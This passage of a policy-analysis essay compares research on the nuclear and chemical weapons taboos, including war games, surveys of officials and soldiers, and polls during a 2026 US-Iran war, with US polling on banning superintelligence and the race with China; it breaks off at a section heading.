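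Players in eight games worried about reputation, which makes sense only if they expected somebody to condemn nuclear use. They could have expected this without sharing the moral judgement. Such worries fit both Tannenwald's theory, which allows for leaders who hold back because they expect an outcry, and T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use, in which reputation is central. The war games therefore suggest that officials took account of the norm, but don't show whether they had internalized it.

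Undergraduates at Stanford played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials. The crisis was imaginary for both groups, so this cannot explain the difference.

### Telling officials what the public thinks

If officials are more cautious than the public, public approval of a nuclear strike matters only if it affects what officials do. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles. Participants read three scenarios in which the researchers varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike.

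| Scenario | Effect of high public support |
|---|---|
| Iran attacks with chemical weapons, and the participant's country considers using nuclear weapons first | Participants were more likely to endorse a strike and to expect their country to carry one out |
| North Korea has used a nuclear weapon, and the participant's country considers nuclear retaliation | British officials were affected; the effect was not statistically significant among American officials or British parliamentarians |
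| India threatens Pakistan with nuclear weapons | All groups found India's threat more credible |

The result for Iran is hard to reconcile with a taboo among the officials whose answers changed, because a poll contains no new information about the weapon or its victims. But the experiment may overstate the effect. Mentioning a poll in a scenario encourages readers to take it into account, whereas a minister in a real crisis would also hear from generals, lawyers and allies.

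Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion has less effect on retaliation because other considerations take over once someone has broken the taboo. There is also a simpler possibility. Suppose that officials endorse a strike when they think its benefit *b* is greater than its political cost, and that the cost is

k × (1 − p),

where *p* is the share of the public that supports the strike and *k* is how much the official minds public opposition. If *k* is 10, raising public support from 30 to 70 percent lowers the cost from 7 to 3. Only officials who put the benefit between 3 and 7 will change their answer. After a North Korean nuclear attack, many officials may put the benefit of retaliating well above 7, and they would endorse it whatever the poll said. The effect of public opinion would then be smaller even if officials cared about it just as much.

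The lack of a significant effect among American officials and British parliamentarians could also be due to chance. Researchers can rarely recruit many such people, and small samples often miss moderate effects.

The finding that public support makes first use more acceptable to officials has alarmed some campaigners. Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons wrote a response to the study, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*. Herzog (2026) replied for the researchers in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, calling in part for a clear boundary between analysis and advocacy. The finding can also give campaigners hope, because officials who become more willing to use nuclear weapons when the public approves should also become less willing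 when it objects. In an interview with Oxford DPIR, Sukin suggests that public education and messages that reinforce the norm may help to restrain leaders.

### What soldiers said in 1944

Soldiers have more reason than civilians to want a weapon that might save their lives. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a declassified 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. The United States was in a total war with Japan, which had used chemical weapons, so these soldiers were probably among the groups most likely to abandon the taboo.

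The study reports that up to 91 percent of the soldiers supported using chemical weapons against Japan. This figure combines the 24 percent who wanted the United States to use the weapons first with the 67 percent who wanted to use them in retaliation. The soldiers who favoured retaliation supported a rule against using gas as long as Japan did not use it against Americans.

At least three-quarters of the soldiers therefore did not favour starting chemical warfare. In their essay in *The Culture of National Security*, Price and Tannenwald point out that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops dug into the tunnels and caves of the Pacific islands, and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. But soldiers may not have known that Japan posed no such threat, and some may have opposed first use because they feared being gassed themselves.

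In list experiments, about a quarter of Americans today support using chemical weapons, which is close to the 24 percent. The questions and populations are too different for the match to mean much, but the 1944 figure is relevant to whether approval would be higher in a real war than in a survey. Only a minority of these soldiers supported using gas first, even in one of the most brutal campaigns of the Second World War.

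The army exposed some of the soldiers to tear gas in training, as it still does with recruits, and those soldiers were less supportive of using chemical weapons. The study concludes that visceral experiences can strengthen a taboo. Tear gas is far milder than lethal gases, but it gives a soldier some idea of what it is like to choke. The exposure may have made the soldiers sympathise with the victims or fear that Japan would reply with gas, and the result doesn't show which.

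### Soldiers and nuclear orders today

UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports a survey of 750 American veterans and serving personnel in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. In the survey, 44 percent said they would comply with an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, and 42 percent said they would refuse. Most of the others said that it would depend, or that they would question the order, protest or resign.

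Fewer service members would probably refuse a real order than say they would in a survey, because refusing can end a career or lead to prison. But even a few refusals could matter if they came from senior officers, and a president cannot assume that everyone would obey.

The same survey asked who should be able to authorise nuclear use. About a third wanted the president to keep sole authority, 47 percent wanted to limit nuclear use to extreme circumstances, and 21 percent said that nuclear weapons should never be used. Among those who wanted limits, 62 percent would allow the weapons only in response to a nuclear strike on Americans. So about half of the sample, counting these respondents and those who answered "never", rejects first use, at least in the abstract.

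Support for the president's sole authority fell by ten percentage points over the two weeks of the survey. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab that ran it, thinks the nuclear taboo may be growing stronger. The drop is weak evidence for that. If the three phases of the survey were about equally large, the margin of error on a change between two of them would also be about ten points. People may also want to limit a president's authority because they distrust the president, whatever they think of nuclear weapons.

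### Americans at war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched a full-scale attack on Iran, the country in Sagan and Valentino's 2017 vignette. Americans often rally behind their president at the start of a conflict. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed the polls from March and April and found no rally that reached a majority. The most favourable early poll, by Fox News, showed opinion evenly split, and almost all polls taken after the first week put approval in the thirties. Donald Trump's own approval rating fell from 41 percent before the attack to 39 percent in early April.

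Support rose by a smaller amount when the fighting began. In YouGov's *Few Americans support USA military action against Iran* (2026), from the week before the attack, 27 percent supported using military force against Iran and 49 percent opposed it. In the first full week of March, YouGov found 38 percent in support and 47 percent opposed. Most of the new supporters had apparently been undecided. By April 20, support was down to 31 percent in another YouGov poll, though the question was worded differently.

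In Koch and Wells's control group, approval of a nuclear strike ordered by the president was 45 points higher than preference for one. When Trump actually went to war, support rose by only 11 points. A president who relied on the approval figures from vignettes could badly overestimate how many people would come to support a decision they had not favored. The comparison is imperfect, because Trump ordered an air campaign rather than a nuclear strike and is an unusually divisive president.

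Americans were especially opposed to a ground war, with between 60 and 78 percent against sending ground troops to Iran, depending on the poll. In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* (2026), 62 percent opposed sending ground troops, and only about a third supported air strikes on military targets. By July, most Americans thought the war was not worth fighting, according to AP-NORC.

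Many also objected to attacks that would hurt civilians. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, 55 percent said it would be morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. About a quarter found such strikes acceptable, and a fifth were unsure. Among Republicans, 51 percent found them acceptable, compared with 7 percent of Democrats.

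This result does not show that people reject the views found in the 2017 experiment, where about 60 percent approved of destroying an Iranian city, because the questions are too different to compare. The institute asked whether the strikes would be moral, without mentioning any benefit such as saving soldiers' lives. Carpenter and Montgomery found that many people who call attacks on civilians wrong will still choose to bomb a city.

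### No poll on nuclear use

No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they would approve of using a nuclear weapon in this war. Ramsay and Gallagher found only three questions on nuclear matters in the first two months, all about Iran's nuclear programme: whether the 2025 strikes on it had succeeded, whether to accept a deal that let Iran keep its enriched uranium, and whether an agreement would stop Iran from building a bomb. The questions on nuclear weapons that YouGov reported in July were about which countries have them and whether that is a concern.

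The nearest substitute is a question about Trump's April 7 post, which threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make a deal. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) reports that some observers took this as an implicit nuclear threat. Three-quarters of Americans reacted negatively to the post and a fifth positively. However, the post didn't mention nuclear weapons, and people who disliked the threat might still support a strike that could end a war.

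AP-NORC also found that only 27 percent of respondents had much trust in Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. The figure was almost the same for using military force abroad and for dealing with other countries. As Ramsay and Gallagher point out, respondents were probably giving their general opinion of Trump.

### The real war and the invented one

The war is not a clean test of the 2017 vignette, both because of the missing question and because it lacks the conditions that made nuclear use attractive in the story.

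| | The 2017 vignette | The war that began in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | Iran hits an American aircraft carrier, killing as many as died at Pearl Harbor | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| Congress | Declares war | Gave no authorisation before the attack |
| American soldiers killed | 10,000, with about 20,000 more deaths expected | 13 in the opening months |
| Ground invasion | Under way | None in the opening months |
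| Alternatives to escalation | None in the main versions | Ceasefires and negotiations |

Who attacks first probably matters a great deal. Some of the largest surges in presidential approval in American history followed attacks on Americans. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's rose by 39 points after September 11, 2001. In the vignette, Iran is clearly to blame, but in the Institute for Global Affairs survey on the real war, 30 percent held the United States most responsible and 28 percent held Iran most responsible. Fewer people therefore had a reason to want revenge than in the vignette.

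The small number of American deaths also makes low support for nuclear use likely, even if the experiments are right. In the 2024 experiment by Slovic and colleagues, only about a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike when continuing the war would lead to 100 American deaths. A poll that found similar support today would fit that result, but it could not show what respondents would want after 10,000 American deaths.

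People can oppose sending ground troops and still support nuclear use. In the vignette, respondents choose between sparing soldiers and sparing Iranians, and someone unwilling to lose soldiers in Iran might well prefer the bomb if the army were already there. But the polls suggest that many Americans would look for a way to avoid that choice. In mid-March, 66 percent wanted to end American involvement quickly even without achieving every goal, while 27 percent wanted to fight on until the country had achieved them all. Similarly, nearly half of respondents to Carpenter and Montgomery's open question rejected both the ground war and the strike.

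Sagan and Valentino predicted what people will accept once their country has been attacked, has lost thousands of soldiers and sees no other way to win. The 2026 polls show how much would have to go wrong before most Americans saw a war in those terms, but they do not show that the prediction is false. Repeating the original vignette now would at least show whether living through a real war with Iran has changed Americans' answers. The invasion of Ukraine apparently did not change Russians' answers.

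### Whether public opinion restrains leaders

Trump attacked Iran when about a quarter of Americans supported doing so and almost half were opposed, which is evidence about how far public opinion restrains a president. Presidents can also change opinion. CBS News found that approval of military action to stop Iran from making nuclear weapons grew in the days after Trump's State of the Union address on February 24, leaving the public split when the war began.

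The public would have even less opportunity to stop a nuclear strike. The president alone has the legal authority to order one. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren recounts Richard Nixon's 1974 boast that he could pick up a telephone and kill millions of people within 25 minutes. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that the speed of nuclear weapons and the small number of people needed to use them limit how much democratic control is possible. Protests and polls would come too late unless a president had openly considered a strike for days or weeks.

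Public opinion therefore has to work mainly through what leaders and their advisers expect. The war games and *Atomic Responsiveness* both suggest that it can. Players in the war games worried about reputation, and officials in *Atomic Responsiveness* became more willing to endorse first use when the public supported it. Sukin and Seitz found in a survey experiment that public opinion also affects how credible people find a nuclear threat, particularly when a democracy makes it. If other governments judge threats in the same way, a public known to oppose nuclear use makes its leader's threats less credible as well as restraining the leader.

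The expectation of an outcry is a fragile restraint, however, because it depends on who is president. A president who does not expect to face voters again, or who believes that success will win them over, has less reason to fear one. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran*, argue that the war has increased the risk of nuclear use because of Trump's psychological characteristics, and they call on Congress and senior officials to prevent it.

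Voters have more influence over decisions that take months. An invasion needs troops, money and continued political support, and a president who orders one has to defend it as casualties mount. In the Institute for Global Affairs survey, 56 percent of Americans said the war was affecting their vote at least somewhat. That gives politicians a reason to avoid a long, unpopular ground war, but it protects much less against an order that a president can issue in minutes.

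## Polls and experiments on superintelligence and the race with China

Developing advanced AI takes months or years and enormous investment, so voters have more time to object to it than to a nuclear strike. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI since 2025, but most concern AI in general, and only some describe superintelligence or mention a rival.

### Opposition to building superintelligence

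The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, commissioned one of the first large surveys on the subject. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to the institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop "superhuman AI" until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

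Before answering, respondents read a description of the technology, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reprints. It described AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, outmaneuvers human organizations and improves itself. Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Thirty percent then chose "never", which leaves about 34 percent who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe.

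The conditional answer is compatible with the proposed taboo, which covers only superintelligence that nobody can control. But someone who is merely cautious would choose it too, so the 64 percent figure does not show how many people hold a taboo. The 30 percent who said "never" come closer to treating superintelligence as unthinkable, although they were not asked what they would want if another country were about to build it.

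A year later, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of this opposition may be to the companies rather than the technology. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a poll from the same month, found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who opposes superintelligence for that reason might accept it from a government laboratory, whereas a taboo would apply no matter who built it.

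The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. The statement mentioned no drawback, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when asked only whether they agree or disagree, so the figure probably overstates firm support.

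In the 2025 survey, people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do. Among those with high scores, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. This resembles Logan's finding that members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons were more reluctant to use them. But the test included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly reflected awareness of the dangers. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were less cautious, and 46 percent of them supported unrestricted development.

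### Slowing, regulating and banning

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The share was 63 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). It was 65 percent in a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, and 64 percent in an October AP-NORC poll (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). In each poll, at most 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly.

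More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

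Regulation has the broadest support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

Support for stopping varies much more and seems to depend on the alternative. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. In that poll, 48 percent thought AI was now so advanced that development should pause, while others wanted to continue because of its potential benefits.

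| Proposal | Alternative | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | None: people rated each proposal separately | 64% |
| Pause in development (Politico, September 2026) | Continue, for the potential benefits | 48% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | Three others, including slowing down | 30% |
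| Ban on AI more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

These polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the alternatives may not explain all of the variation. But the AI Policy Institute found the same pattern within a single survey. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent the standards. So at least 42 percent of voters, or two-thirds of those who had chosen the ban over no regulation, did not choose it over standards. The institute concludes that much of the support for a ban is really opposition to leaving AI unregulated.

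The question was about a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI, so those voters have not necessarily rejected a ban on superintelligence. At least 48 percent of the sample must have both preferred standards to that ban and agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. Someone who accepts gradual progress but opposes superintelligence can hold both views.

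The distinction matters for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The ban on superintelligence is closest to what most people say they want. The pause and the rules on precursors would be easier to attack, because opponents could offer mandatory standards as a milder alternative.

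Supporters of the bill also need voters who care enough to put pressure on Congress. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that high. Some of them may think politicians can do nothing about it, or may not really believe their answer about extinction. Either way, a politician who ignored their fears would lose few votes.

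### When restraint means falling behind

The polls above mostly measure what people want without naming a rival. In the Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Taegan Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

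The poll does not necessarily show that fear of China overrides fear of extinction. A "real possibility" may be a small one, and only 17 percent of respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity. Opinion was also divided on the poll's other question, where the argument against a pause was AI's potential benefits and only 48 percent favoured one. The prospect of falling behind may therefore explain little of the split.

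Change Research, another polling firm, found clearer support for restraint. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, and made them choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the American lead. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally.

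Support for caution was higher still in a Fox News poll of registered voters. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

| Poll | Form of restraint | Drawback named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach | None directly, but the alternative would keep the country ahead of rivals | 8 in 10 in favour |
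| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules | Less competitive American companies | Majority in favour |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority in favour |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down | Possibly falling behind | Split |

The wording of these questions probably explains much of the difference. The Fox question offered caution with no statement that it would let China win, so respondents could hope for both safety and leadership. In the Change Research surveys, respondents who doubted that rules would make the country lose its lead could choose rules without feeling they were giving up much. Slowing down is harder to combine with staying ahead.

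Timing and sampling may also have affected the results. Politico surveyed adults, while Change Research surveyed registered voters five months earlier, before the leaders of AI companies began publicly calling for a slowdown. A narrow majority can be only a few points from an even split, and a small change in wording could produce that difference. None of the four questions was about superintelligence, so even the most favourable result does not show that Americans would let China build it first.

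The idea of giving up a lead also assumes that the United States has one, which few Americans believe. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 18 percent thought they were level, and a third were not sure. Voters who think China is already ahead may have found it easy to "cede" a lead they did not think existed. The same belief could make others more eager to catch up, so its effect on support for restraint is unclear.

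### How much Americans value leadership

Surveys can make public support for American leadership in AI look stronger or weaker depending on how they count the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. RAND concludes that the public gives a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win the competition. In the Pew survey a year later, only 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important.

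Another 34 percent in the Pew survey called leadership somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent, close to the 72 percent who rated it 6 or higher in the RAND survey. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but perhaps only four in ten feel strongly about it.

Neither survey asked what people would give up for leadership. The AP-NORC poll comes closer, because it asked people to rate several goals for the government's handling of AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". But people could rate every goal as important, so the answers do not show which goal they would give up.

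Many people see competition with other countries as a good reason to develop superhuman AI but still want to wait. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 59 percent called it a good reason, while 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, so at least 23 percent must have held both views. This overlap is better evidence that people would accept the disadvantages of restraint than answers to a question that never mentions rivals. It is still indirect, because agreeing that competition is a good reason in general is easier than watching a rival pull ahead.

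Some voters would avoid the choice by slowing China down. In the March 2025 survey by Change Research, a majority supported both maintaining the American lead and slowing China's AI development. The AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. Such controls could reduce the disadvantage of restraint at home, but their supporters may only want to win the race. In the institute's survey, 55 percent of voters supported international coordination on AI and 26 percent opposed it.

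In the RAND survey, people more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND takes this to mean that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than their knowledge of AI. If so, explaining the technology's dangers might do little to reduce that worry.

Support for racing China could also depend on which danger people have in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who mainly fear misuse by a hostile government have a reason to want their own country to build powerful AI first, but those who fear that nobody could control it have no such reason, because an American system would be just as dangerous as a Chinese one.

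### The partisan divide

Republicans care more than Democrats about staying ahead. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. In the Politico poll, Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead over China and other countries. The parties are closer on the danger. Landymore reports that 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

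Goddard's headline attributes the polarization to fear of China. That is a plausible explanation for the split on the question about falling behind, but the parties divide just as much on some questions that do not mention a rival. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 people in June and July whether the government had done enough to regulate AI.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
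|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 84% | 83% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May and June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| Development should pause (Politico, September 2026; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
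| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, October 2026) | About three-quarters | About half |

People answering the Annenberg question were judging a government led by Donald Trump, which probably widened the gap between the parties. The results on AI's speed are harder to explain, because two almost identical questions produced very different gaps. Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart in the YouGov poll and about 25 points apart in the AP-NORC poll four months later. Between the two polls, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Trump rejected a slowdown because China might gain an advantage.

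Republican voters may have followed Trump's lead. If so, they responded differently from those in Gelpi and Assaf's experiment, who did not become more willing to use nuclear weapons after reading Trump's statements about them. Opinions on AI are newer and may be easier to change. But the two pollsters use different samples and answer options, so comparing their polls cannot establish whether opinion really changed.

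In the Change Research surveys, naming China may have affected Republicans' answers. In March 2025, when the drawback was that American companies would be less competitive, majorities in both parties chose stricter rules. In April 2026, when the drawback was losing the lead to China, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents, though more Republicans still favoured it than opposed it. Any change could also be due to the year that passed between the surveys.

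The share of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 percent in February and March 2026 to 58 percent in June and July. Each survey included a little over 500 Republicans, so the margin of error on that change is about 6 points. The rise may be due to chance, but a large fall is unlikely. A candidate who opposed all regulation of AI would disagree with most Republicans.

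### Experiments on the arms race

To measure how much the race with China affects opinion, researchers need to vary it at random. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, published an early experiment of this kind in 2019, as part of a survey of Americans. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

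- a nationalist article, which quoted a senior National Security Council official and called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- an article on the risk that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- an article on the same risk that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Everyone rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

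On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on one policy barely predicted their view on the other. Sukin and colleagues similarly found that many people supported both a ban on nuclear weapons and their own country building them. In the AI survey, though, each statement mentioned its policy's drawback. Some respondents may have wanted a stronger military position from which to negotiate, and others may not have noticed the tension between the two policies.

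Most of the articles made little difference, but the one that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. People who read it agreed more with cooperation than with investment, and were more likely to see the two as incompatible. This suggests that a warning about the race itself can weaken support for racing.

The result is fragile, because the Hawking article warned of the same war and had no clear effect. Perhaps respondents trusted Musk more, or the appeal to common humanity distracted them from the danger. Chance is another possibility. With three articles and two statements there were six comparisons, and if each had a 5 percent chance of producing a false result, the chance of at least one would be

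1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, or about one in four.

This assumes the six comparisons are independent, which is not quite true, but it shows why a single effect among six needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

All respondents, including those who read no article, had already been told that a race was under way, so the nationalist article's lack of effect does not show that Americans are unpersuaded by the argument about China. The experiment tested whether different arguments about a race change people's minds, and could not test what happens when people start to believe in one. It was also run years before most people had used a chatbot, concerned military AI, and did not ask about banning anything.

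Later research also found that brief messages have little effect. In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), 58 percent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 55 percent of those who read one sentence warning that it could "spell the end of humanity" and 59 percent of those who read one sentence on its benefits. These differences are much smaller than those between polls that offer people different alternatives. A choice between a ban and safety standards gives people more to weigh than a vague warning does, because they can see what they could have instead.

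A direct test would ask randomly chosen groups the same question about banning superintelligence and change only what they are told about China. One group could read that China is close to building it, another that China has stopped and allowed inspections, and a third nothing about China. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be at most about 4.4 points. The test would show how many people support a ban only if China holds back too.

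People's existing assumptions about China would affect the third group's answers. Respondents to the GovAI survey estimated how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on each of five problems. The average estimate was highest, at 48 percent, for making AI systems act in line with human values, and was 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. These estimates are years old, but if opinion is still similar, many Americans think China's cooperation is about as likely as not. A question that presents China's advance as certain would then describe a more hopeless race than the one they believe in.

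## Whether the weapons findings carry over to a superintelligence taboo

The weapons experiments suggest a pessimistic forecast for a ban on superintelligence. The argument has three steps:

1. Many people abandon a norm against a weapon when breaking it would bring a large benefit.
2. The belief that a rival is racing to build superintelligence makes building it first look like such a benefit.
3. Public support for a ban would therefore fall just when the ban mattered most.

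### Testing the pessimistic argument

There is good evidence that many people abandon the norm against nuclear use. Support for a nuclear strike on Iran, for example, rose with the number of American soldiers at risk. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* reports new research that also casts doubt on the strength of the taboo in China.

But even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, at least half of the respondents refused the strike. A taboo requires nearly everyone to refuse, while a ban can survive with steady majority support. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt that the public would treat superintelligence as taboo than to expect support for a ban to collapse.

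A perceived race changes what people will accept. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts, and 53 percent did if another country was developing them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose after news that rivals were developing them, and also after news that allies were. Fear of attack cannot easily explain the effect of news about allies. Perhaps the news made the weapons seem normal, in which case a friendly country's AI programme, like a rival's, could weaken the norm.

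People probably assume that their own army would control such weapons. A country can answer a rival's drones with its own, but a superintelligence that nobody controls would not protect the country that built it. A race therefore makes building one attractive only to people who think their country could control it, or who would gamble on that.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that governments are in a "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, instead says the two governments are not yet worried enough to halt development, and expects the political will to appear once leaders understand the risk. The same question applies to voters. Explaining the danger could strengthen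 support for a ban if voters underestimate the danger, but not if they already understand it and would rather take the risk than lose the race.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists kept working on the atomic bomb although they knew how dangerous it was, and he expects people to build superintelligence, if they can, for some of the same reasons. But those scientists worked in secret during a war, so their choices are weak evidence of what voters would accept.

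The last step of the pessimistic argument is the weakest, because people can want their country to keep up with a rival and still want a ban that covers both. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, competition from other countries raised support for American weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit them. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 74 percent of Americans favoured a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. At least 60 percent had found convincing the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand, so at least about a third must have found it convincing and supported the treaty anyway.

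A perceived race therefore mainly threatens support for restraint by one country alone, which few campaigners ask for. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. But until such a treaty exists, public support for the idea does little to stop a government from racing.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in seven countries. Five of the publics preferred international to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Across the seven countries, respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first.

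However, people can lack a preference without being opposed. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed whom Americans would trust to manage increasingly capable AI, and found that people more worried about Chinese dominance were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

### How superintelligence differs from a bomb

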